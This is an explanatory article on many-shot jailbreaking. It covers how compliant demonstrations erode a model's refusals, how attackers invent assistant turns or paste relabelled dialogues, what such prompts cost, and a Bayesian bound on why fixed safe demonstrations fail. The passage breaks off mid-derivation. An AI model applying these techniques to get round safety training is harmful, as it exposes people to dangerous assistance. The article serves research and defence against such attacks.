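# Safe and harmful in-context demonstrations: why an attacker who can keep adding examples limits the defence

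## What are harmful and safe demonstrations, and who controls them?

A large language model is a program that receives a text, the prompt, and writes a continuation of it. Both texts consist of tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with some software around them. A prompt can include worked examples as well as a question, and the model tends to imitate the examples. Examples of an assistant answering dangerous requests make the model more likely to answer one, while examples of refusals make it less likely to. Both attackers and people trying to protect assistants have used this tendency. When both add examples to the same prompt, the outcome depends partly on who can add more.

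### Prompts, turns and the context window

Every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. At the start of 2023, a window held around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* now lists 1 million tokens for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 2,500 pages, at the help page's rate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

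A conversation with an assistant is a list of messages, called turns, each labelled with a role, user or assistant. The model usually keeps nothing between turns, so the software sends the whole list again whenever the user writes something new. Programmers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), where their own code supplies the list. OpenAI describes each text request as independent and stateless, and has developers pass in the earlier user and assistant messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that the caller can write them. Developers have ordinary uses for this, such as showing the model the format they want, but it also lets whoever sends the request make up what the assistant said earlier. Developers also get a separate field, the system prompt, for standing instructions for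 the whole conversation.

### In-context learning

Worked examples influence a model through in-context learning, in which the model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Suppose a prompt contains twenty customer reviews, each followed by a one-word label, and then a twenty-first review without one. A capable model will usually write a label of the same kind, although the prompt never describes the task. The effect doesn't carry over to a new prompt without the examples. Researchers call each example a demonstration, or a shot.

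A model can learn one feature of the demonstrations, such as their format, without learning another, such as compliance. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) began every demonstrated response with "Answer:" and then made a harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, copied that opening in 86.9% of its refusals. Google's Gemma-4-31B almost never copied it when refusing.

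Developers also want to keep in-context learning. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that attacks built from harmful examples become more effective as examples are added, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. Performance on harmless question-answering tasks followed the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues warned that if the same internal circuits produce both, it may be hard to stop the attack without damaging ordinary in-context learning. The similar curves only suggest a shared mechanism, but they make it doubtful that a developer could disable harmful in-context learning alone.

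### The attack and the defence

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to decline requests for help with things like weapons or fraud by giving it good responses to imitate and rewarding better responses over worse ones. This safety training makes refusal much more likely, but it does not necessarily remove the model's ability to answer. A jailbreak is any method of getting the model to comply with such requests despite its safety training.

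In October 2023, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed a jailbreak and a protection that both rely on in-context learning. Wei and colleagues (2026) later published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Their in-context attack puts harmful requests, each with an answer that complies, in front of the request the attacker cares about. Their in-context defence puts harmful requests, each with a refusal, in front of whatever the user asks. Write $x$ for the final request, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for a harmful request and a compliant answer, and $u_j$ and $r_j$ for a harmful request and a refusal. The two prompts then look like this:

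$$\text{attack: } [x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x] \qquad \text{defence: } [u_1, r_1, \dots, u_m, r_m, x]$$

Harmful and safe demonstrations have the same layout and differ only in the responses, and neither requires access to the model's weights. Wei and colleagues used a handful of examples and argued theoretically that a few can be enough. Anil and colleagues extended the attack to hundreds of examples, which longer context windows had made possible. This version is called many-shot jailbreaking.

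A demonstration can also pair a harmless request with a helpful answer, as most demonstrations in everyday use do.

| Demonstration | Request | Response | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Complies | Attacker |
| Safe | Harmful | Refuses | Defender |
| Benign compliance | Harmless | Helps | Developers and ordinary users |

Papers use these names inconsistently. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, use "benign" for the refusal-style examples that a defender adds, while Dai and Patel use it for helpful answers to harmless requests. The difference matters because benign compliance demonstrations, like harmful ones, show the assistant doing as the user asks. Dai and Patel tested whether models treat the two as interchangeable and rejected the idea for all four models they studied. Adding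 benign compliance demonstrations made two of the models less likely to answer a harmful request and one slightly more likely, with no significant effect on the fourth. A finding that "benign examples" protect a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters used.

### What the attack success rate counts

Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, but they differ in what they count as a success. Zhang and colleagues count responses that GPT-5 judges to break the rules for that type of request. Dai and Patel count every response that the classifier WildGuard does not mark as a refusal, so a vague or useless reply counts as a success for the attacker. They use 1,404 harmful requests and two random draws of demonstrations for each. Anil and colleagues also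 use a refusal classifier, but they measure the probability the model assigns to particular harmful answers as well, which can show that an attack is making those answers more likely even while the model still refuses nearly every time.

The attack success rate is often above zero even with no demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' text-only attacks, attempts on GPT-5.4 succeeded about 11% of the time before any harmful examples were added, in part because the final request already carried an adversarial alteration. The demonstrations contribute only the rise above that baseline. The rate is also an average per attempt, so a low rate is weaker protection than it sounds when an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, a 2% success rate would give about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. Repeated tries at the same request probably aren't independent, so the true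 figure could be a good deal lower.

### The order of moves and the attacker's budget

The attack and the defence meet in one prompt when someone attacks an application whose developer has already added safe demonstrations. In that contest the developer moves first. The developer chooses $m$ safe demonstrations before any user arrives and puts them at the front of every conversation. The attacker then writes $k$ harmful demonstrations and the final request, which gives the combined prompt

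$$[u_1, r_1, \dots, u_m, r_m,\; x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k,\; x].$$

The developer has to choose $m$ without knowing $k$ or what the attacker will ask about. The attacker can send a prompt, look at the response, and try again with a larger $k$.

Safe demonstrations also go into every request, including harmless ones, whereas the attacker adds harmful demonstrations only to the attack. The safe demonstrations take up tokens and can make answers worse. When Zhang and colleagues added eight refusal-style examples to ordinary benchmark tasks, the average score of one model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, fell from 79.1 to 76.8. A developer therefore has a reason to keep $m$ small even when nobody is attacking.

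In the simplest version of the contest, only the context window and the price of tokens limit $k$. Let the window hold $W$ tokens, let the developer's text take up $D$, let the final request and its answer take up $R$, and let an average harmful demonstration take up $h$. Then

$$k \le \frac{W - D - R}{h}.$$

The developer could in principle squeeze $k$ by making $D$ enormous, but that would leave ordinary users no room either.

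Anil and colleagues used attack prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, and Anthropic reported testing up to 256 demonstrations, which suggests roughly 270 tokens per demonstration. At that length, a window of 1 million tokens would hold around 3,700 demonstrations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a 70,000-token prompt costs about 56 cents and a full window about $8. The price drops to $0.20 per million tokens for text that the service has already stored from an earlier request, so trying a new final request after the same examples would be cheaper still. These figures only describe what an attacker could afford to send and are not evidence that the attack works on Claude Fable 5.2.

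Writing the demonstrations is fairly easy. Anil and colleagues had a model without harmlessness training produce them, and Dai and Patel collected 1,492 in a similar way. Anil and colleagues also found that demonstrations on different topics from the final request still worked if they were varied enough, but failed if they all came from one narrow topic.

### Pasting a dialogue and writing the history

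How an attacker can add demonstrations to the prompt depends on their access. Someone typing into a chat website controls only their own messages. They can paste an invented dialogue into a message, but the service labels the whole paste as a single user turn, so the invented answers lack the label that real assistant turns carry. Someone with API access can write the earlier assistant turns directly, with the same label as genuine ones. Anil and colleagues note that the plain form of many-shot jailbreaking needs API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users insert a conversation history.

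Pasted dialogues can still be harmful. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, and replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes affected how effective the attack was overall but hardly altered how fast it improved with more examples, and the odd labels seemed, if anything, to help the attacker. The experiment is limited evidence about chat websites today, because it used an old model, Claude 2.0, and a fairly mild behaviour (insulting replies to harmless questions). Still, it suggests that an attacker without the right labels can make up for the wrong ones with a longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen3-VL-8B, spreading the same demonstrations over several turns of dialogue, and the attack's success still rose with the number of demonstrations.

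For models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation, Anthropic has since stopped accepting requests that end with a partly written assistant message for the model to continue. The API still accepts invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

An attacker with their own API account writes the entire prompt, including the system prompt. Unless the company serving the model inserts safe demonstrations, the prompt will contain none ($m = 0$), which makes the attacker's task simpler. The in-context defence therefore mostly protects applications that a developer has built on top of a model, where users can add text but cannot edit the developer's part of the prompt.

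### The claim, and two stronger ones

Suppose the defender fixes $m$ safe demonstrations in advance and the attacker can then add harmful ones without limit. Suppose also that each harmful demonstration pushes the model towards compliance by at least some minimum amount, and that no safe demonstration pushes it back by more than some maximum. Then, for any $m$, there is a number $k$ of harmful demonstrations that outweighs the safe ones. Beyond $k$, further harmful demonstrations raise the lower bound on the expected harmfulness of the response. Zhang and colleagues describe the same process as evidence accumulating for a harmful or a safe mode of behaviour, and acknowledge that a fixed set of refusal examples may not be enough when the harmful ones span many topics.

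The argument covers only defences made of a fixed set of safe demonstrations, so it does not show that every defence must fail. A company can instead shorten the context window, which Anthropic called the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, though users would lose the benefit of long inputs. It can also classify and modify prompts before they reach the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a technique of this kind cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) is the hardest case to reconcile with the argument. It describes a defence that appends one fixed safe demonstration at the end of the prompt, after the attacker's text. In experiments, this defence substantially reduced attack success on both open-weight models and models behind an API. Since it used only one demonstration ($m = 1$), position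 seems to matter a great deal, and a count of demonstrations does not capture position.

The claim also doesn't imply that the attack works on every model. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B almost always refused when Dai and Patel gave it up to 128 demonstrations, even when all of them were harmful. The argument requires each harmful demonstration to add some minimum push, so it gives the attacker no guarantee at any $k$ against a model that such demonstrations barely affect. A test with at most 128 demonstrations can't show whether GPT-OSS-20B is such a model or would start complying at several hundred.

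## Why do a few demonstrations change how a safety-trained model behaves?

Researchers have proposed two explanations of why harmful demonstrations make a model more likely to comply. The first is that the model has a harmful and a safe way of responding, and the demonstrations are evidence about which one fits the conversation. The second is that reading demonstrations affects the model much as brief training on them would. The first explanation gives a formula for how many demonstrations are enough, although real models satisfy its assumptions only roughly.

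### Two modes in one model

The first explanation comes from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. In it, Wei and colleagues assume that the probabilities a language model assigns to texts are a weighted average of two other sets of probabilities. The harmful mode, $P_H$, favours conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, and the safe mode, $P_S$, favours conversations in which it refuses. For any text $s$,

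$$P(s) = \lambda P_H(s) + (1-\lambda) P_S(s), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

$\lambda$ is the prior weight of the harmful mode, its weight before the model has read any demonstrations. The model behaves as if it picked a mode at random at the start of each conversation and kept to it. The formula describes only the model's outputs, so it doesn't require two separate parts inside the model. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small, but Wei and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect exactly zero, because natural language is complex and the training text contains toxic material.

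A few harmful demonstrations can quickly increase a small weight on the harmful mode. Suppose a bag holds 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin, and someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly. Every head doubles the odds that it is the two-headed coin, and after seven heads in a row the odds are 128 to 99 in favour. The tosses change the odds but not the coin. In the same way, harmful demonstrations shift the weight between the two modes without changing either mode. If the bag held no two-headed coin, no run of heads could make one likely. Likewise, demonstrations would have no effect on a model with no weight on the harmful mode ($\lambda = 0$).

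Wei and colleagues give each answer $a$ a harmfulness $R(a)$ between 0 and 1. The risk of a prompt $p$ is the average harmfulness of the answers the model would give to it:

$$\mathcal{R}(p) = \sum_a P(a \mid p)\, R(a).$$

If every answer scores either 0 or 1, the risk is the probability of a harmful answer. The risk is $\mathcal{R}_H$ when the model is entirely in the harmful mode and $\mathcal{R}_S$ when it is entirely in the safe mode.

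### Three assumptions

Both modes must give each request the same probability, whatever came before it, so that only the responses provide evidence about which mode is active. This assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, since transcripts in which an assistant helps with crimes probably contain more follow-up requests for similar help. It also implies that the harmful mode has the same weight for every final request, whereas real models refuse some harmful requests more reliably than others.

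The argument also assumes that earlier conversation doesn't change each mode's answers. For any set of demonstrations $D$ and final request $x$, this means $P_H(a \mid D, x) = P_H(a \mid x)$, and likewise for $P_S$. Taken literally, this is false at least for Llama-3.1-8B, which copied a demonstrated opening into most of its refusals in Dai and Patel's experiments. But a copied opening doesn't make a refusal more harmful, so this failure weakens the argument only slightly. Zhang and colleagues partly relax the assumption in their version of the theory by letting the probability of each demonstration depend on the ones before it.

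The last assumption sets the minimum push. There must be a positive number $\Delta$ such that, for every harmful request $x_i$ and compliant answer $y_i$ in the demonstrations,

$$\ln \frac{P_H(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_S(y_i \mid x_i)} > \Delta.$$

With $\Delta = 1$, the answer is at least 2.7 times as probable in the harmful mode as in the safe one, and a refusal is at least 2.7 times as probable in the safe mode as in the harmful one. Strictly, $y_i$ has to be the most probable answer in the harmful mode. But nobody has a model that is purely in that mode, so Wei and colleagues accept answers written or edited by hand, as long as they are harmful.

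### From the assumptions to a lower bound

Let $D$ contain $k$ harmful demonstrations, and let $p = [D, x]$ be the whole prompt. Once the model has read $p$, the weight of the harmful mode is no longer $\lambda$ but

$$w = \frac{\lambda P_H(p)}{\lambda P_H(p) + (1-\lambda) P_S(p)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and $w$ is called the posterior weight. The probability of an answer $a$ is now $w P_H(a \mid p) + (1-w) P_S(a \mid p)$. It differs from the harmful mode's probability by

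$$(1-w)\,\bigl[P_S(a \mid p) - P_H(a \mid p)\bigr].$$

Ignoring signs, the differences in the bracket add up to at most 2 over all possible answers. Harmfulness never exceeds 1, so the model's risk and the harmful mode's risk differ by at most $2(1-w)$. From the formula for $w$, the quantity $1-w$ is at most $P_S(p)/(\lambda P_H(p))$. Therefore

$$\bigl|\mathcal{R}(p) - \mathcal{R}_H(p)\bigr| \le \frac{2}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{P_S(p)}{P_H(p)}.$$

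The ratio on the right splits into one factor per demonstration. The requests cancel, because both modes make them equally likely. Each response contributes its own factor, because earlier text doesn't affect either mode. By the minimum push, every factor is below $e^{-\Delta}$:

$$\frac{P_S(p)}{P_H(p)} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_S(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_H(y_i \mid x_i)} \le e^{-k\Delta}.$$

The demonstrations don't change the harmful mode's own risk either, so $\mathcal{R}_H(p) = \mathcal{R}_H(x)$. Putting these together gives the lower bound:

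$$\mathcal{R}([D, x]) \ge \mathcal{R}_H(x) - \frac{2}{\lambda} e^{-k\Delta}.$$

Suppose the attacker wants the risk to come within $\epsilon$ of the harmful mode's. It is enough for the subtracted term to be no larger than $\epsilon$, which happens when

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{2}{\lambda\epsilon}.$$

The prior weight $\lambda$ appears only inside a logarithm, so reducing it helps the defender little. With $\Delta = 1$, if safety training made $\lambda$ a hundred times smaller, the attacker would need only about five more demonstrations. The bound covers prompts without safe demonstrations, and a version for prompts with both kinds has to subtract the evidence from the safe ones.

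### A worked example

If $\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, then $2/(\lambda\epsilon)$ is 4,000 and its natural logarithm is about 8.3, so nine demonstrations are enough.

The bound can be compared with the exact risk in a simple case. Suppose that the harmful mode always gives a harmful answer, that the safe mode never does, and that each demonstration contributes exactly $\Delta$. The risk then equals the posterior weight, and Bayes' rule gives

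$$w = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + k\Delta\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The expression inside the brackets is the log-odds of the harmful mode, the logarithm of the ratio of its weight to the safe mode's weight. Each demonstration adds $\Delta$ to these log-odds. The function $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off near 1.

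| Harmful demonstrations ($k$) | Lower bound on risk | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below zero | 0.01 |
| 2 | below zero | 0.07 |
| 4 | below zero | 0.36 |
| 5 | below zero | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Risk can't be negative, so the bound gives no information until $k$ exceeds $\ln 200$, about 5.3. Four or five demonstrations can still be harmful, since the exact risk at five is already 60%. The exact risk passes 95% at eight demonstrations, but the bound doesn't reach 95% until nine. The bound is loose mostly because of its factor of 2, which allows for the largest possible disagreement between the modes and counts it twice.

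In practice neither mode has to be so pure. Zhang and colleagues let the harmful mode give a harmful answer with probability $p_h$ and the safe mode with a smaller probability $p_s$, which makes the attack's chance of success

$$p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,w.$$

Under this formula, success can level off well below 100% however many demonstrations the attacker adds.

### Why fewer safe demonstrations are enough

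The same derivation works for a prompt with $m$ safe demonstrations and no harmful ones, with the two modes exchanged. The risk is then at most

$$\mathcal{R}_S(x) + \frac{2}{1-\lambda} e^{-m\Delta},$$

and it comes within $\epsilon$ of the safe mode's risk when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{2}{(1-\lambda)\epsilon}.$$

With the numbers above, four safe demonstrations are enough for the defence, and nine harmful ones are enough for the attack. A well-aligned model starts out almost entirely in the safe mode, so dividing by $1-\lambda$ adds only 0.01 to the defender's logarithm, while dividing by $\lambda$ adds 4.6 to the attacker's. Wei and colleagues note that this agrees with their experiments, in which one or two safe demonstrations worked as a defence and successful attacks took more harmful ones.

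The agreement is weaker than it looks. With no demonstrations, the harmful mode in this example has a weight of 0.01, so the risk is already within 0.05 of the safe mode's. The exact formula therefore gives zero as the number of safe demonstrations needed, and the figure of four arises only because the bound is loose. Safe demonstrations make a real difference only when something else in the prompt has raised the harmful mode's weight.

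Wei and colleagues also tested safe demonstrations against other kinds of jailbreak. One added a string of characters that an automated search had found to weaken refusals. One safe demonstration cut this attack's success rate on Vicuna, a small open model, from 60% to 12%, and two cut it to 4%. Another jailbreak used a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Two safe demonstrations cut its success rate on Vicuna only from 59% to 48%. The theorem doesn't represent either attack, so it can't explain why the defence worked so much better against the first.

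### Does every demonstration count equally?

Measurements suggest that later demonstrations have less effect than earlier ones, although assuming a constant minimum effect makes the number needed easy to calculate. Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4 using AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. The attack success rate was 1% with five harmful demonstrations, 46% with ten, 79% with 15 and 81% with 20. In log-odds, the average gain per demonstration was about 0.9 between five and ten, 0.3 between ten and 15, and less than 0.03 between 15 and 20, even though the slow start and steep middle of the success rates resemble the sigmoid that a constant gain would produce.

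Some of this flattening may have other causes. If the model's harmful mode only sometimes produces a usable answer, that would cap the success rate. Averaging over requests that start to succeed at different numbers of demonstrations also gives a curve that rises more gradually than the curve for any single request.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version in which the evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations, $N$:

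$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ acts as the prior, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the effect of each further demonstration shrinks. Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether it would say various statements, with up to 128 demonstrations of answers that matched a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Directly altering the model's internal activations to make the persona more or less likely acted like a change in $b$. For strengths of alteration not used in the fitting, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

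This is good evidence that a starting bias and accumulated evidence add up in log-odds, at least for yes-or-no answers about personality. Writing out harmful instructions is a different behaviour, so it could follow a different curve. Bigelow and colleagues' assumptions about likelihood imply that the evidence grows in proportion to $N$. They added the discount that slows this growth on empirical grounds, because earlier measurements of in-context learning followed power laws.

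The number of demonstrations an attacker needs depends heavily on how fast the evidence grows with $N$. With $\lambda$ still at 0.01, giving the harmful mode a weight of 95% takes eight demonstrations if the evidence equals $N$, and 57 if it equals $\sqrt{N}$. Dai and Patel fitted their own results using $\ln(N+1)$, with a coefficient estimated from the data. If that coefficient were 1, the attacker would need 1,880 demonstrations. The attacker eventually reaches 95% in all three cases because the evidence has no upper limit. If it had one, the attacker might never reach 95%, however many demonstrations they added.

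One plausible reason for the slowdown is that demonstrations overlap, so a tenth example of the same kind of fraud adds little to the first nine. Zhang and colleagues account for this by subtracting a penalty for each pair of harmful demonstrations, with a larger penalty for similar pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of demonstrations, so if the average penalty stayed constant, enough harmful demonstrations would make the model safer. That is implausible, so the correction can only be an approximation for short prompts.

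Taken literally, the theory also predicts a stronger attack than experiments show. If the harmful mode almost always complied and the safe mode complied 1% of the time, a compliant answer would be about 100 times as probable in the harmful mode, and $\Delta$ would be about 4.6. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a single demonstration would then raise the harmful mode's weight to about half. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, one demonstration raised the attack success rate on Vicuna only from 1% to 8%. $\Delta$ is probably better treated as a measure of how strongly a model responds to a demonstration than as a ratio of real probabilities.

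### Evidence for two modes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts text and images. They collected its hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, from responses to prompts with different mixtures of demonstrations. They then compressed the hidden states to fewer dimensions and fitted them with one, two, three and four bell-shaped clusters.

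More clusters always allow a closer fit, so they compared the results by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = d \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of data points, and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower values are better.

| Clusters | BIC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,988 |
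| 2 | 96,813 |
| 3 | 100,323 |
| 4 | 104,936 |

Two clusters clearly fit best, which supports describing this model's behaviour with two modes. This is much weaker evidence about how the model moves between them. The hidden states came from the model's responses, and refusals are worded very differently from compliant answers, so two clusters would be likely under almost any theory of jailbreaking. Two bell-shaped clusters can also fit a single lopsided or curved group of points better than one bell-shaped cluster does. Most importantly, the test doesn't check whether each demonstration shifts the balance between the modes by the amount that Bayes' rule requires. A model that simply switched modes after a certain number of harmful examples could produce the same two clusters.

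In a second, more direct test, Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to some of their attack results and used it to predict the success rate for other combinations of demonstrations. The predictions were typically off by about 3.5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to be useful. But most of the measured success rates lay between about 10% and 75%, and a sigmoid is close to a straight line over much of that range. The fitted equation also had separate terms for the number of harmful demonstrations and their share of the total, whereas the theory adds up evidence from the counts alone. The result is therefore better evidence that attack success is predictable than that the model follows Bayes' rule.

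### Are language models really Bayesian?

If the theory is right, safety training could lower the prior weight of harmful behaviour without making it any harder to learn from demonstrations. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. They fitted a formula derived from Bayes' rule to each version's responses as demonstrations accumulated. The assistant version started with a lower prior on unsafe behaviour, but with enough demonstrations both versions were almost entirely in the unsafe mode.

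Training methods may differ in what they change. In small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial data, a small amount of training to imitate good examples changed mainly the prior. Training on pairs of better and worse outputs also changed what the models had learned about the individual tasks.

Arora and colleagues concluded that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove that models use Bayes' rule. On seven assistant models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, their Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, relative to the average of the measured values. A sigmoid in the logarithm of the number of demonstrations had an error of 0.160, and a power law 0.168. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did better on the artificial data when they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted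 the rest.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They tested the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian learner's prediction already averages over the data that might come next, so if the learner generates some of that data and then reads it, its predictions may change but shouldn't drift in one direction on average. In three experiments, language models violated this property, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

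Falck and colleagues tested in-context learning in general rather than refusals, but their result still counts against reading $w$ as a belief that the model calculates exactly. It is a weaker objection to the lower bound, which requires that harmful demonstrations keep adding enough evidence but not that the model calculates the amount correctly.

### Demonstrations as fine-tuning steps

Chen and colleagues propose the rival explanation in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, changing its weights slightly at each step to make the example's answer more probable. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can undo safety training, and Chen and colleagues argue that harmful demonstrations have a similar effect for the length of one prompt, without changing the stored weights.

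Chen and colleagues build on research that compares in-context learning with training. Several groups had shown that simplified transformers (the type of network behind current language models) can learn to process examples in a way that mimics training steps. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison, arguing that context affects part of the network in the same way as a small, structured change to that part's weights. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks.

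For ordinary fine-tuning on $N$ harmful examples, Chen and colleagues write the new weights as

$$\Theta_{\text{harm}} = \Theta_0 - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L_i,$$

where $\Theta_0$ is the original set of weights, $\alpha$ (unrelated to the exponent above) is the step size, and $\nabla L_i$ is the direction in which the error on example $i$ rises fastest. Each example adds a step, so the total change grows with $N$. They then approximate how far $N$ demonstrations move the model's internal representation $Z$ of the final request:

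$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla Z(x)\, \nabla L_i.$$

The factor $\eta$ is again a step size, but the sum is now divided by $N$, so the formula gives an average over the demonstrations instead of a total. If every demonstration pushes the representation in the same direction by the same amount, the average is the same for one demonstration as for 256. With a fixed $\eta$, the formula can therefore explain which way the representation moves, but not why the attack gets stronger as demonstrations are added.

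The two obvious repairs both need further support. The step size could grow with $N$, perhaps because a longer run of demonstrations takes up more of the model's attention, but the derivation doesn't establish this. Replacing the average with a sum would restore the growth, but the approximation is valid only for small changes, so it would be least reliable for the longest and most effective attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation leaves out details of the network, how it generates text and how developers aligned it.

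Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show that the effect of harmful demonstrations grows with their number. Each model was given the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations. The hidden state at the end of each prompt was then plotted as a point on a two-dimensional map, made beforehand from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. With one demonstration, the points lay among the harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. As demonstrations were added, the points moved step by step towards the harmless requests, and with 16 they lay entirely on that side. The models seem to have stopped representing the request as something to refuse.

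This drift fits both the fine-tuning explanation and the two-mode theory. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of a behaviour correspond to position along a line in the model's internal space. If so, accumulating evidence would by itself move the representation steadily. A direct test of the fine-tuning explanation would compare the drift with the change in a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

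A model's hidden states also shift when the examples are harmless. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models read sequences of steps through a network of points, and their hidden states shifted systematically as the number of examples rose. That shift was almost at right angles to the directions that encoded the network, so it seems to have had little to do with the content of the task. Some of the drift in the jailbreak experiment could also be a general effect of reading more examples. Repeating that experiment with 16 harmless demonstrations would show how much of the drift this explains.

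The order of the demonstrations might better distinguish the two explanations. In the simple form of the two-mode theory, the evidence is a sum, so rearranging the demonstrations should make no difference. Dai and Patel found a strong recency bias when they mixed harmful demonstrations with harmless, helpful ones, with later examples influencing the response more. Successive training steps can produce such a bias because later steps partly overwrite earlier ones, but the averaged formula above also ignores order. A recency bias would also help Chen and colleagues' defence, which puts its refusal example last.

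## Why can a fixed set of safe demonstrations not cancel an unlimited number of harmful ones?

In the two-mode theory, a fixed number of safe demonstrations can lower the log-odds of the harmful mode only by a fixed amount, so an attacker who keeps adding harmful demonstrations eventually outweighs the safe ones. This conclusion depends on several assumptions and on the defender having to choose first.

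### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a prompt contains $k$ harmful and $m$ safe demonstrations. Let $a$ be the amount by which one harmful demonstration raises the log-odds of the harmful mode, and $b$ the amount by which one safe demonstration lowers them. Once the model has read them all, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + ka - mb.$$

Zhang and colleagues give this formula for jailbreaks. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) had already derived a similar one in *ICLShield* for a different attack. In that attack, someone slips poisoned examples into a prompt so that the model gives a particular wrong output whenever a trigger appears. Their formula multiplies the prior odds by one factor for each poisoned example and one for each clean example. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum like the one above.

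With $\lambda = 0.01$, the log-odds start at about −4.6. If $b = 2$, two safe demonstrations lower them to −8.6. If $a = 1$, the attacker needs four harmful demonstrations to bring them back to −4.6, and from there the attack proceeds as if the safe demonstrations weren't there. In general, the attacker needs another $b/a$ harmful demonstrations to offset each safe one.

Adding $m$ safe demonstrations has the same effect as dividing the prior odds, $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, by $e^{mb}$, which is about 55 for the two in this example. The model starts further from compliance, but each new harmful demonstration still has the same effect. With $m$ fixed, $mb$ is constant, while $ka$ grows without limit as the attacker adds harmful demonstrations.

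Zhang and colleagues also write the formula in terms of $r$, the harmful share of the demonstrations. The evidence favours the harmful mode when $r$ is greater than $b/(a+b)$, which is two-thirds in this example. A longer prompt with the same mixture is more dangerous if $r$ is above two-thirds, and safer if it is below. If $m$ is fixed, an attacker can push $r$ as close to 100% as they like by adding harmful demonstrations.

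### A lower bound for mixed prompts

The formula above gives the exact log-odds if every demonstration of a kind counts equally. A guarantee has to allow for variation, so it uses the weakest possible harmful demonstration and the strongest possible safe one. The minimum push $\Delta$ already covers the harmful ones. For the safe ones, the extra assumption is that no refusal $r_j$ to a request $u_j$ supplies more than some amount $B$:

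$$\ln \frac{P_S(r_j \mid u_j)}{P_H(r_j \mid u_j)} \le B.$$

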